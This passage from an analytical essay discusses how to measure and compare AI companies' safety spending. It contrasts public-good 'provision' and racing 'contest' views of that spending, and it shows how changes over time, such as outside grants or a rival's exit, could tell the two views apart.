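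Safety budgets are hard to compare because companies may define safety spending differently. One might count only research on controlling future systems, while another includes content moderation, computer security and legal compliance. Staff numbers have the same problem, since an engineer who makes a model more reliable may work for a product team at one company and a safety team at another. Staff numbers also leave out computing power, which can be a large part of the cost of an experiment.

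The provision and contest views also require different measures. In the provision view, shared knowledge depends on the total amount of useful research, so a developer that spends 5% of a budget of 10,000 adds more (500) than one that spends 20% of a budget of 1,000 (200). For the contest view, the second developer's 20% may be more informative, because it shows how much the company is willing to give up in the race. A single ranking of developers by safety spending would confuse the two measures.

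Even a perfect figure for safety spending in one year would not show which view is right, because all the views can explain a low budget. Rivals might be free riding on one another, rushing for the lead or ignoring harm to others, or their managers might sincerely believe that the danger is small. Changes in spending over time would distinguish the views better. If an outside grant paid for a safety method that every developer could use, the provision view predicts crowding out, meaning that developers would spend less of their own money on safety. If a close rival left the market, the contest view predicts that the remaining developers would become more careful, while the basic provision game predicts no increase in their total safety research, provided the departing rival had not been paying for any.

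To use events such as a rival's departure, researchers would need figures from before and after the event that measure the same things. The event might also coincide with a new law or a public accident, and with only a few frontier developers, one such coincidence could spoil the comparison.
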